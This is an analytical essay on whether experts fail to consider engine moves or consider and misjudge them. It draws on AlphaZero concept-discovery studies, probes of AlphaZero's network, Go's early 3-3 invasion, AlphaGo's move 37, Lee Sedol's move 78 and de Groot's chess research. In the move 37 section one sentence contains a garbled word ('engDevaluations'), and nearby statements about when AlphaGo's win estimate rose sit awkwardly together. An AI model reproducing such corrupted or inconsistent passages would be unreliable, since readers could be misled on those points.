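In AlphaZero's line, Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster wanted it in the first place. Each side has spent one extra move, and the only difference on the board is that Black's pawn now stands on h6. The game continues

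10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4

Black castles, the players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black's knight then moves to g4, which opens a line for Black's bishop to attack the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black takes the queen and White takes the bishop.

White has given up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. Human players usually sacrifice the queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but here White just continues developing pieces. White stands better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the black king vulnerable. According to Schut and colleagues, White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

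Schut and colleagues acknowledge that chess players have long known about provoking a pawn advance to weaken a king's defences. They regard combining this with a slow queen sacrifice four moves later as potentially new. The grandmaster may have considered 9.Bg5 but misjudged it because the sacrifice never came to mind, or may never have considered the move at all. The published comments on this puzzle do not show which happened.

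*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* works through the same position and questions whether a missing concept was to blame. The post gives a more ordinary reason for 9.Bg5, which is that Black's standard plan of advancing the f-pawn is less effective with the pawn on h6. Players often know a concept and spot it, the post argues, but miss a critical move in the variations, and weighing ideas against each other is often harder than finding them. On this account, AlphaZero's advantage in these puzzles is mainly better calculation, the one source of superhuman play that Schut and colleagues meant to leave aside. Their method does not exclude it, because the chosen lines come from AlphaZero's search as well as its network.

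A second puzzle for the same concept supports the same conclusion. AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, beside White's king. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster readily explained in ordinary terms that the queen move stops a knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn on f4 and puts the queen on a better square in case White later advances to b4. The grandmaster called that advance "not natural". The grandmaster already had the vocabulary to explain the move, but seems to have lacked the plan, or the willingness to push a pawn there. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four.

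Schut and colleagues admit that they do not know clearly what the two puzzles have in common. A graph of links between concept vectors connects the concept with two familiar ones, space and recapture, but this does little to define it. They argue that any description in words will make a new concept sound like an old one, because the words already stand for old ideas. That is a fair point, but it makes the claim of novelty hard to refute, since no resemblance to a known idea could count against it. The claim then rests mainly on the novelty score.

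Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *Position* (2025) that people and machines have different concepts and need a shared vocabulary that includes new terms. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It might call an idea "super_chess_37", find out where a player's understanding stops, set puzzles just beyond that point and answer questions. This would be a better test than showing players examples without discussion, because a player could say they already know the idea or ask why their own move fails. Kim and colleagues concede that it would also be harder to evaluate, because every conversation would go differently.

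### What the grandmasters considered

The grandmasters' comments bear on the question more directly than any score, because they sometimes show which moves a player considered. In one puzzle in the preprint, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's first move, g4, but missed the queen move that follows it, Qg2, saying that it "didn't occur to me". This is about as direct a report of an unconceived move as a player can give. But Qg2 is a follow-up, and moving a queen one or two squares to support an advance is a familiar idea. Failing to think of it in that position is a much smaller lapse than lacking the concept.

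Elsewhere in the preprint by Schut and colleagues, grandmasters named AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. One rejected move was 18.a4, a pawn advance on the edge of the board. These players had thought of the move and, if AlphaZero was right, misjudged it. They may still have missed the plan behind it.

A few comments cannot show which error was more common, but Schut and colleagues may have the data to find out. They asked the grandmasters to list candidate moves in order of preference. If AlphaZero's move was usually on the list but not first, the players were mostly misjudging it. If it was usually missing, they were mostly not thinking of it. The answers given after the lesson could also show whether the move had risen from a lower place or appeared on the list for the first time. The team has withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy, so the published results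 give only the number of puzzles solved.

As a possible cause, they suggest that people develop biases about which concepts matter in which positions, how important they are and how they can combine, while AlphaZero forms its own links between positions and concepts. For example, AlphaZero gives material less weight and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. Kim adds that it does not follow the beginner's rule against moving the same piece twice in the opening. In another of the puzzles, most players would continue an attack on the black king by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen with 37.Qc1 and regroups on the opposite side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

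Biases of this kind, like the Go norm about the third and fourth lines, could lead a player to overlook a move or to misjudge it. A player can make either error without lacking a concept, since every master knows that pieces can move from one side of the board to the other.

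## The case that humans knew the moves and misjudged them

Long before AlphaGo existed, Go players had a name for one of its most influential moves and a standard reason for not playing it. Moves like this make the best case that people misjudged what engines play. If a textbook warns against a move, its author must have considered it, so an engine that wins with the move has exposed an error of judgement.

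### The 3-3 invasion

Go players name the points near a corner by their distance from the two edges. Many games begin with stones on 4-4 points, also called star points. A stone there leaves room for the 3-3 invasion, in which the opponent plays at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner. If White holds the star point and Black invades, after eight moves Black has most of the corner and White has a wall of stones facing outwards. In the traditional sequence, Black then reaches around one end of the wall on the second line, White blocks, Black connects, and White repairs a weakness in the wall.

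All About Go's *An Introduction to Joseki*, a teaching page on joseki (standard corner sequences), gives the usual objection to invading early, which is that the corner is small compared with the influence of the wall the opponent gets. Lin (2017), in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, writes that players did accept the invasion when the usual ways of approaching the corner were poor, for example because the opponent had already extended along both sides. Against a star-point stone with no support, he writes, it "would have undoubtedly been ridiculed".

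AlphaGo Master, the version that played 60 online games against professionals around the start of 2017, invaded this way at move 19 against Kim Jiseok and at move 29 against Gu Zihao. In AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), the professional Michael Redmond counts early 3-3 invasions in only two of the 60 games, but about 40 in a later set of 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself. He says the first two were shocking because they defied "the common knowledge of pros". According to another AGA E-Journal column, a teacher a year earlier would have screamed at a pupil who played the move.

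*Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains that AlphaGo left out the last four moves of the textbook sequence, in which Black reaches around the wall and White repairs it. Black has the next turn with or without those moves, so the only difference is the four stones. Without those stones, Black's corner is slightly less secure, but Black can still escape along the side or finish the sequence later. White's wall also stays weaker, so Black has taken the territory and given up only moderate influence in return.

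Professionals then worked out an explanation, which AlphaGo could not provide. Lin reports that Li Zhe, a Chinese professional, described the invasion as a way to take away the star-point stone's base, the room near the edge that a group needs to be safe from capture. In a game in April 2017, Li Zhe invaded at move 7 and later placed a stone near White's resulting wall. Ten moves after that, it was hard to say which side was attacking. Under the old theory, the wall was White's reward, but Li Zhe treated it as a group that White might have to defend.

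Two more of AlphaGo's choices suggest that people overrated walls in general. In one game, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, which a Go proverb associates with defeat. This gained four points of territory and gave its opponent both strength and influence, but AlphaGo kept White's stones apart and won. Baker and Fan write that most players would reject such a sequence "in an instant". In the Magic Sword, a complicated corner sequence, AlphaGo often accepted being shut in for territory. Baker and Fan say that most players would not consider this variation because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. If so, those players had a reason against it, and the reason was wrong. A single systematic error, overvaluing this kind of influence, would explain all three cases without assuming that players lacked a concept.

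### Earlier 3-3 invasions

People had also played early 3-3 invasions. In *The Reign of Ke Jie*, a 2017 forum thread, the Go writer John Fairbairn insisted that "none of this is really new". He cited a game by Hayashi Yutaro in a 1928 Japanese tournament, a 1967 game between two players named Fujisawa, and one between Zhou Lanyu and Guo Bailing from around 1650.

Fairbairn later found an example from top-level play, which he described in *Early-early 3-3* (2024). In the first game of the 1980 match for the Tengen, a major Japanese title, Yamabe Toshiro invaded at move 12 against Kato Masao and then played the traditional finishing moves. When Fairbairn checked the game with KataGo, it rated the invasion as the best move available and also rated the finishing moves favorably.

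When the players discussed the move after the game, Yamabe asked whether it had been too early, and Kato thought that perhaps it was. This is unusually good evidence of misjudgement, because two leading professionals examined a move that an engine approves of and doubted it for the textbook reason. It is weaker evidence that Yamabe had anticipated AlphaGo's idea, since he said he had invaded mainly because he did not know what to do elsewhere. Other posters in the thread pointed out that his opponent already had stones along the sides, and that older books allowed the invasion in such positions. On their account, an invasion is "early" if it comes before the opponent has extended along the sides, whatever the move number.

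### The rook's pawn and long-term sacrifices

The best-known study of a chess engine's style is *Game Changer* (2019), by grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Women's International Master Natasha Regan. They had access to more than two thousand unpublished AlphaZero games, according to The Week in Chess' *Game Changer (AlphaZero)*. According to Sadler and Regan, AlphaZero often advances a rook's pawn, one of the two pawns that start on the edges of the board, until it is close to the enemy king. AlphaZero also gives up pawns and pieces for long-term advantages.

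Both habits were familiar, but experts were surprised by how well they worked. Peter Heine Nielsen (2019), who led the analytical team of Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, writes in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* that most chess experts would have thought it impossible to give up material for a long-term initiative against Stockfish, until they saw AlphaZero do it. His comment describes experts underestimating a known strategy, since nobody can think a strategy impossible without having thought of it.

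A fragment from the 2017 match between AlphaZero and Stockfish combines the two habits. AlphaZero, playing White, has a pawn on h6, two squares from the black king on g8. Black's queen stands in the corner on h8. The game continued

46.Qb4 Nc5 47.Rxc5 bxc5 48.Qh4 Rde8 49.Rf6 Rf8 50.Qf4

White's queen attacks a rook, and Black's knight moves to c5 to block the attack. White then gives up a rook for the knight. By the usual count this leaves White four points behind, since White has a bishop for Black's rook and two extra pawns. But the knight was the piece best able to challenge White on the dark squares around Black's king, and without it White's other rook can settle on f6. That leaves Black's queen only two moves. It can go to g7, where White's h6 pawn captures it, or take the rook on f6, where White recaptures. Black is ahead in material but has to play without the queen. Six moves later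 Black gives up the queen for the rook, and soon loses.

The trap works because the pawn on h6 guards g7. The pawn has a similar effect when Black has a bishop on g7. It drives the bishop back to h8, where the bishop is hard to bring into play and leaves the king short of squares. Nielsen gives an AlphaZero game in which White pushed the pawn to h6 after the queens had been traded, so the pawn could usefully cramp the king even without an immediate attack.

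Sadler and Regan name human players who had used similar ideas. The rook move to f6 reminded Sadler of a game from 2000 in which Judit Polgar put her queen on the same square against Laurent Fressinet, tying down his king and the rook in the corner. They also reprint a 2007 game in which the young Carlsen advanced his rook's pawn two squares against Vasily Ivanchuk, pushed it again on the next move and won. Nielsen recalls that leading players were sacrificing a pawn for long-term compensation in the Anti-Moscow Gambit that same year. AlphaZero chose the same sacrifice but advanced its rook's pawn at move 9, whereas human players had usually done so later or not at all.

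Sadler and Regan write that much of AlphaZero's play matches two centuries of accepted human wisdom. Keene (2019) reports in *Game changer*, a review of their book, that they concluded it plays in the style of former world champion Garry Kasparov. Sadler told DeepMind (2018) that reading the games was "like discovering the secret notebooks of some great player". If AlphaZero's ideas had been unfamiliar, its play would probably not have reminded him of human players so often.

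### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

If AlphaZero used the same concepts as people and weighed them more accurately, many of its surprising moves would be ones people could describe but had underrated. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues searched its network for familiar chess concepts.

They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. For example, one rule might assign 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some concepts came from Stockfish's scoring formula, and the team wrote another 116 themselves. They used linear probes to test whether the network represented each one. Like the concept vectors of Schut and colleagues, a linear probe gives each activation in one layer a weight. The weighted sum, plus a constant, predicts the concept's value. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts that total into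 a probability.

The team fitted the weights on positions from human games where they knew the concept's value, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They kept the probe this simple so that it could only detect the concept in the network instead of computing it independently.

They then tested each probe on new positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

r² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

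A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. The team repeated this for every layer and many stages of training. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw board position and random numbers.

AlphaZero's network contained many human chess concepts. Once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position from the tenth layer onwards with an r² above 0.75. Other probes could predict with high accuracy whether a player could capture the enemy queen or faced a threat of checkmate. When the team estimated how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's value estimate, the results approached the piece values that beginners learn. The probes did badly on some concepts, many of them about pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop.

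A probe can find only concepts that researchers define in advance, so these results do not rule out further concepts of the kind Schut and colleagues looked for. A high score shows only that the activations contain the information, and the network may be using something else that usually occurs alongside the concept. Still, the results show that self-play led AlphaZero to much of what people already knew, which makes it less likely that its strength depends mostly on ideas foreign to people.

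McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's openings with more than five centuries of recorded human games. They used entropy to measure how varied the players' first moves were. Entropy is zero if everyone plays the same first move and 4.32 bits if all 20 legal first moves are equally common.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, from 1400–1800 to the end of the twentieth century | 0.33 bits | 1.87 bits |
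| AlphaZero, three training runs | 4.32 bits | 2.76 to 3.02 bits |

Early players overwhelmingly preferred to advance the king's pawn, and people adopted alternatives slowly, whereas AlphaZero began by treating all 20 possible first moves alike and then discarded the worst. The direction of these changes matters more than the exact numbers, because the early human figure comes from only 135 games and AlphaZero's training is designed to keep some variety in its choices. The games do not show whether early players had judged the other 19 moves inferior or had never examined them.

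The Berlin defence, one of Black's replies in the opening called the Ruy Lopez, was a known move that human players misjudged, and they corrected the mistake before AlphaZero existed. For a long time they thought it slightly worse for Black than the usual pawn move. Then Vladimir Kramnik championed it, other leading players took it up, and theory came to regard it as sound. AlphaZero quickly came to favour it too. In two of four training runs it gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and in the other two it gave nearly as much to the usual pawn move.

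People also overrated some known moves. Matthew Lai, a DeepMind engineer interviewed in *Game Changer*, said that AlphaZero rediscovered many popular human openings during training and often dropped them later because it found refutations.

### Known moves with new follow-ups

Those who think humans had not conceived the moves can accept every precedent and still deny that people knew the engine's plan. Replying to Fairbairn in *The Reign of Ke Jie*, a poster called Shaddy argued that AlphaGo had played the same move as the invader in the 1928 game, but with a new idea behind it. In his account, the invader meant to play the traditional sequence to the end and then limit the wall's influence, whereas AlphaGo left the wall unfinished because the opponent would probably have to spend another move on it.

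Lin likewise calls the omission a blind spot, because everyone who had learned the joseki would have played the last exchanges automatically. If he is right, the textbook writers may have been correct about the only version they examined, since the full sequence does give the opponent too much in many openings. They misjudged the invasion because they had not conceived of stopping early, much as the player in Halpern and Rêgo's example misjudges a choice after leaving out a later move.

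This is a good explanation of the 3-3 invasion, but misjudgement still played a part. Go players leave local sequences unfinished all the time, so nobody had to invent a new kind of plan. Someone had to ask whether those four moves were worth playing, and the belief that the invasion was bad gave people little reason to ask. Yamabe played the full sequence and KataGo rated it favourably, which suggests that not everything depends on the omission. The invasion's value also depends on the defender's replies. When Ke Jie tried an early invasion against AlphaGo in May 2017, AlphaGo played a different reply that left its wall harder to attack.

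The chess examples also include some new plans. In a 2018 game AlphaZero, playing Black, let Stockfish capture an advanced rook's pawn. Sadler had considered that pawn one of Black's strongest assets and had expected Black to exchange a bishop for a knight. AlphaZero instead used the time to advance its pawns on the other side of the board and shut in the white king. Sadler had overrated the pawn, but he also writes that the strategy took him "completely by surprise", which suggests that he had not considered it.

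Nielsen gives an example in which experts may not have considered even the first move. When Carlsen played Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in Shamkir in 2019, Mamedyarov could have pushed his rook's pawn to h3, beside Carlsen's king, as Nielsen thinks AlphaZero would probably have done. Mamedyarov chose a conventional plan instead, and nobody paid any attention to the position in the live commentary or at the press conference. *Game Changer*, which has a whole chapter on advancing the rook's pawn, had been out for months by then. The example shows that players can know a general idea and still fail to apply it in a particular position, although someone may have looked at the move without mentioning it.

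### How much a precedent proves

Precedents found afterwards may also be coincidences. Suppose players choose a certain move for no good reason in one of every 1,000 positions where it is possible. A database with 14,000 such positions should then contain about 14 examples, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in a million. One would therefore expect a few early 3-3 invasions over more than three centuries even if no school of players had understood the idea.

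The number of precedents also depends on what counts as the same move. In *alphago self-analysis by fan hui* (2017), Fairbairn and a strong amateur called Uberdude argued about another move AlphaGo favoured, a corner attachment (a stone placed directly against an enemy stone). Fairbairn found it in more than 1,000 earlier games and traced it to Hashimoto Utaro in the 1930s. Uberdude replied that many of those games had other stones nearby that gave players a special reason to play it. He searched again for positions where the area around it was empty, as it was when AlphaGo favoured the move.

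| Games searched | Positions found | Attachments played |
|---|---|---|
| Large database of earlier human games | 13,790 | 57 (0.4%) |
| Hashimoto's games as White | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| 20 games between two versions of AlphaGo | 7 | 5 (71%) |

Human players clearly knew the attachment, but almost none treated it as the normal choice in these positions. The professional Chang Hao said he had learned it for handicap games or for settling stones under pressure. A player with that training would recognise the move but might never consider it in a quiet opening. The AlphaGo sample is tiny, but the difference in habits is too large for the exact percentage to matter much.

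If one earlier example were enough to show that an idea was old, people would lose credit for many of their own discoveries too. Go Seigen, one of the great players of the twentieth century, was famous for new corner sequences, but according to Fairbairn in *Go Seigen's Josekis*, lesser-known players had often used them first, sometimes long before. A player who sees why a move works and builds a way of playing around it has added something, even if someone else had played the move before.

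Written verdicts are better evidence than old games. One of the clearest shows Takagawa, a leading Japanese professional, considering a move and misjudging it, in a 1964 textbook that Fairbairn quotes in *Early-early 3-3*. Takagawa shows a star-point stone with a wide extension along one side and asks how the opponent should play. He calls the 3-3 invasion wrong because the natural reply would maximise the value of that extension. Engine analysis contradicts this verdict, as Fairbairn accepts, although he doubts that any amateur, or even most professionals, really understands why.

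## Two one-in-ten-thousand moves: AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. DeepMind put the same odds, 1 in 10,000, on each player's most famous move. AlphaGo's was move 37 of game 2, and Lee's was move 78 of game 4, three days later. People often cite move 37 as proof that an engine had an idea beyond human reach.

### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

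A shoulder hit is a stone that a player puts diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre. The opponent often pushes along underneath and gains territory near the edge, while the first player builds a wall facing the centre.

Whether this trade is fair depends on the line. An opponent who pushes along the third line gains about two points of territory with each stone, because two points lie between the stone and the edge. Pushing along the fourth line gains about three. The shoulder hit is one line above the opponent's pushing stones, so playing it on the fifth line instead of the fourth lets the opponent take about 50% more territory.

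AlphaGo played Black in game 2. After 35 moves, it had stones along the top and bottom of the board, and Lee had groups in the upper and lower parts of the right side. With move 36, Lee put a stone between those groups on the fourth line, at Q11. AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone.

According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), a note based on a lecture at Cornell University, Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his answer, a tenth of his two hours of main time. He played P11, directly above the new stone. AlphaGo extended towards the centre, Lee moved out alongside, and AlphaGo then turned to the lower side of the board. Lee never pushed along the fourth line beneath the black stones. At move 63, AlphaGo took Q10, the point where he would have started.

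Michael Redmond, who was commentating in English, put move 37 on his demonstration board, then shifted the stone to another point because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, also remembers people suspecting that the operator had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which Silver says players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

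Staff at DeepMind's London office were also watching, with Lucas Baker explaining the game. Marc Lanctot, a researcher there, told Dharna and colleagues that Baker paused when the move appeared and said he would not expect to see it in a human game. The staff spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan could be.

Professional opinion of the move then became favorable. Redmond called it creative and unique. An Younggil, another professional, called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit", though he also called Lee's reply exquisite. Lee said that until he saw this move, he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities.

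### Where the figure comes from

After the move surprised everyone, DeepMind's engineers looked up what the program had computed for it. At the start of the game 3 broadcast, a team member explained how the move had come about, according to the blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016). Journalists covering the match first printed the figure of 1 in 10,000. Google repeated it in a post just after the last game, as the chance of the move "being played by a human". Google DeepMind's current page on the program, *AlphaGo*, words it more loosely, as the chance of the move "being used". Leaving out the human makes the number sound like a property of the move.

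Dean explains that the number came from AlphaGo's human-imitation policy, so it estimates how often strong players would choose the move, and not how many of them would think of it. The connection between the two is

chance of playing it = chance of considering it × chance of choosing it once considered

Very different players can produce the same answer:

| Players who consider the move | Of those, players who choose it | Players who play it |
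|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | All | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the first row the move is unconceived for almost everybody, and in the last row everybody considers it and almost everybody rejects it.

One in ten thousand is also less extreme than it sounds. At move 37 the board had 325 empty points. If the policy gave 99% of its probability to ten of them, the other 315 would average about 1 in 31,500 each. On that assumption, people were more likely to play move 37 than the typical move they ignored. Most legal moves in most positions have tiny probabilities and nearly all of those moves are bad, so move 37 was unusual in being good.

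The number also may not describe professionals well. The policy learned from games on an internet server, and *AlphaGo tutorial slides* gives the players' level as 5 dan and above on that server, so most were strong amateurs. Dean adds that the policy on its own won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an older program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs. The policy could predict many of the moves strong players make, but it played much worse than they did. A position this far into a game almost never occurs twice, so the network had to extrapolate its estimate from positions it treated as similar.

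Lee's own move 78 is the best reason not to treat 1 in 10,000 as the limit of human imagination. Google's post gives it the same odds, and Lee thought of it under tournament conditions.

### How AlphaGo found the move and what KataGo makes of it

AlphaGo's prior for P10 was so low that its search may have needed thousands or tens of thousands of simulations before it first tried the move. It could run that many because it had more than a thousand processors. The search would then keep visiting P10, and finally play it, only if the positions that followed scored well.

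Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that those high scores must have come mainly from the value network. The fast rollout policy had learned from human games, whereas the value network had learned from self-play, which could show that such moves were good. Bailey inferred this from the program's design, without a record of the actual search, and the rollouts may have favoured the move too. Bailey also points out that chance affected the training at several stages, so another copy of AlphaGo, trained in the same way, might never have explored moves like this one and learned their value.

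Later evidence makes it unlikely that move 37 was a fluke. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo and found that KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere, then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo had used no outside games at that point, so it must have learned to play the move through self-play.

According to David Wu, KataGo's main developer, a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, which is 2,500 times AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play it. The two numbers measure different things, because KataGo's policy learned to match its own searches rather than human moves. A prior of 25% means that the search often chose moves of this kind in similar training positions, and the network learned to propose them without searching.

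So AlphaGo needed a large search to reach this move, but a network now suggests it without searching. If the move had relied on a deep tactical trick, a network would have struggled to find it that way, and Wu says there is no such trick. A Go player can easily see the likely continuations and the shapes they leave on the board. It is harder to judge whether those shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, and Wu thinks neither people nor engines could settle that by brute calculation.

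This favours misjudgement over a failure to calculate. A professional who had considered P10 would have foreseen roughly what happened next but undervalued it. Wu's explanation is that professionals then lacked the intuition that such an exchange could be good in such a position. But players also rely on intuition to find candidate moves, so the same gap could have kept them from considering P10 at all. Wu remarks elsewhere that engines often suggest slightly better moves that professionals might not consider.

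Wu also thinks the move mattered much less to the game than its fame suggests. Modern engines' evaluation hardly changes over move 37 and the two or three moves after it. Both players had other options that were about as good, and Lee's reply was fine. DeepMind's Silver and Hassabis give the move more weight. Silver credits it with a pattern in the centre that won the game, and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still presents it as the single creative play that showed what AI could do. The engDevaluations are better evidence on this point. Even AlphaGo's own estimate of its winning chances seems to have become high only later. American Go E-Journal reported at the time that, according to Hassabis, the estimate was high from the midway point of the 211-move game.

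If other moves were about as good, a professional who played one of them instead of move 37 would have lost almost nothing. Move 37 is therefore a poor example of people playing worse because they lacked an idea. Their clearest error was mistaking a good move for a bad one when they saw it.

Wu considers the move the same in kind as surprising moves by human experts. A top professional may find a move for one particular position that most strong amateurs would not have considered, and the amateurs may be unable to explain afterwards why it works. Engines have more of the intuition that finds such moves. Wu adds that later engine moves changed professional play far more than this one did.

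### Which error people made about move 37

Both readings appear in Google's post and in Silver's account. Google credits AlphaGo with finding solutions that humans "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". The rule in Silver's account about the third and fourth lines is a judgement that people had made and taught, but he also calls the move something people "had not known about and had not anticipated".

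The strongest sign of misjudgement is that experts saw the move and did not recognise that it was good. If they had merely overlooked it, at least some of them should have understood it as soon as it was played. An amateur who watched the broadcasts recalls that the commentators first suspected an input error, then admitted they did not understand, then objected that such moves were known to be bad, and finally changed their minds. If that memory is accurate, their objection comes close to an explicit judgement against the move. A poster in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* passed on a similar second-hand story the same day, that one of AlphaGo's moves had made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh, but the poster was not sure which move it was.

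These reactions don't show whether spectators misjudged the move or had no idea what it was for, since they would have called it a mistake in either case. The later praise is also weak evidence, because everyone knew that AlphaGo had played the move and had already won the first game. That gave people reason to look for merits they would not have looked for in a pupil's move.

The case for "unconceived" depends on what players had in mind before move 37 appeared, and there is very little record of that. Redmond, Baker and An Younggil all reacted afterwards. Observers said most professionals would not have considered the move, which is plausible but a guess about other people's thoughts. Nobody had asked a group of professionals to write down their candidate moves after move 36, and it is too late to do so now because every serious player knows the game.

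Earlier games would help show whether the idea was old. Silver, Lanctot, Dean and Wu cite no human game with a fifth-line shoulder hit, although An Younggil's word "rare" suggests that he had seen one. The one-in-ten-thousand figure implies that some should exist. If such a shoulder hit was possible in one of every 100 positions that AlphaGo learned from, and people played it there once in 10,000 times, AlphaGo's 30 million training positions would contain about 30 examples. As with the early 3-3 invasions, a handful of precedents would be weak evidence that anyone had understood the idea.

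People already knew the shoulder hit and the value of a wall facing the centre, so they did not lack a concept here. They misjudged this kind of move because the traditional general rule against playing it this high was too strict. In the actual position, most professionals probably never considered P10, because they had ruled it out under that rule before they began to choose. The evidence that they misjudged the kind of move is much stronger than the evidence that they never considered P10.

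### Lee Sedol's wedge

Lee had already lost the match when game 4 began on 13 March. AlphaGo again played Black and held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Then Lee played move 78, a wedge (a stone placed between two opposing stones to keep them apart). AlphaGo answered badly, a white group in the centre broke out, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180. This was the only one of AlphaGo's 74 official games that a human won. Redmond called the wedge "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win.

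The low prior mattered more for move 78 than for move 37 because AlphaGo's search used its human-imitation policy to predict the opponent's moves as well as to suggest its own. For move 37, the figure of 1 in 10,000 estimated how likely a human was to play the move, and AlphaGo chose it anyway after searching. For move 78, the figure also indicated how little of its search AlphaGo was likely to spend on the wedge when it chose move 77 and its earlier moves. At each of those turns, the wedge lay one or more moves deep in the search, where it could receive only a share of the simulations. AlphaGo may have entered the position without examining the move that would defeat it.

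David Ormerod, who wrote commentaries on the match, suspected something like this. A search that concentrates on likely sequences can miss one narrow line that works. But commentators placed AlphaGo's mistake at move 79. The prior for move 78 cannot explain that mistake, because move 78 had already been played and AlphaGo no longer had to find it.

AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances was also wrong. *Human outsmarts AI* (2016) quotes Hassabis's tweet during the game that the program "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87", so its estimate was too high for about eight moves after the wedge. Either the value estimates were wrong for the positions the search reached, or those estimates were accurate but the search was missing another strong white move further on, as it had missed the wedge. Spectators at the time believed that a later move by Lee had also had a very low prior,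 but could not say which.

Once the estimate fell, AlphaGo played a series of poor moves. Some of them used up its own ko threats, which are forcing moves that a player saves for a later fight. Wasting ko threats does not help even against a weak opponent. These moves therefore do not fit the common explanation that AlphaGo chose moves that maximized its estimated chance of winning and, with no sound way to win, played ones that would work only if Lee blundered.

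IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that after the loss Silver cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could look for a fault, and that they found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, one of the team, told the outlet that the "bug" was Lee's ingenious move. That rules out a simple programming error, but a program can run exactly as written and still have learned a bad estimate or divided its search badly. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016) describes a fuller study in September, in which Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang went through all five games with the program's assessments from the time. Such assessments show AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning. To tell whether it had overlooked the wedge, one would also need to know how many simulations the search gave that move before Lee played it.

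Wu's general account of Go engines fits both games. Engines are strongest when many reasonable moves differ slightly in long-term value, as at move 37, and weakest in sharp fights, where one exact sequence decides the result. Wu says professionals still sometimes out-calculate the best engines in such fights, but never beat them through better judgement over a whole game.

### Whether the wedge works

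Lee's move won the game, but it may not have been sound. Within hours, apetresc (2016), in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, asked what would have happened if AlphaGo had answered at L10 instead of K10. Lee might then have had nothing better than a ko, a fight over a single stone that each side could recapture forever if the rules didn't forbid taking it back at once. A player must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, and the side with more threats usually wins. AlphaGo had plenty of threats nearby, so apetresc thought Lee would probably have lost the ko and the group with it.

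An amateur asked this question on the day of the game, and it does not settle whether the wedge works. But AlphaGo's error depends on the answer. If the wedge fails against L10, those who thought little of the move were right, and AlphaGo's mistake was choosing the wrong reply. If the wedge works against every reply, AlphaGo had already made its mistake at move 77 or earlier, by allowing it.

In either case AlphaGo misevaluated the position after move 78, because its estimate stayed high while it was losing. It probably also failed to examine the wedge beforehand, given the move's low prior, but confirming this would require the simulation counts. Lee conceived of the move and judged it worth playing in a game he was otherwise going to lose. That judgement could be right even if the move was unsound, since only AlphaGo had to answer it wrongly.

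## Whether experts fail to look at good moves or look and reject them

Nobody recorded which moves professionals had in mind just before AlphaGo played move 37. Psychologists have recorded this for other positions since the 1930s, mostly in chess, and have found that some strong players never looked at the best move, while others looked at it and rejected it.

### How few moves masters examine

Between 1938 and 1943, the Dutch psychologist and chess player Adriaan de Groot showed players, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, unfamiliar positions from tournament games and asked them to choose a move while thinking aloud. *Thought and choice in chess* (de Groot, 1978) sets out to explain why masters find "the good moves that patzers overlook" (patzers are weak players). De Groot expected masters to choose better moves and calculate deeper. They chose better moves,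 but they did not calculate deeper or consider many more moves. Players at all levels typically looked at fewer than a hundred positions before deciding.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki, De Groot divided the process of choosing a move into four phases. Players take in the position, then try out some sample variations, which usually leaves two serious candidates. They analyse those two in depth and then check their conclusion. A move that drops out before the detailed analysis therefore gets very little of the player's time.

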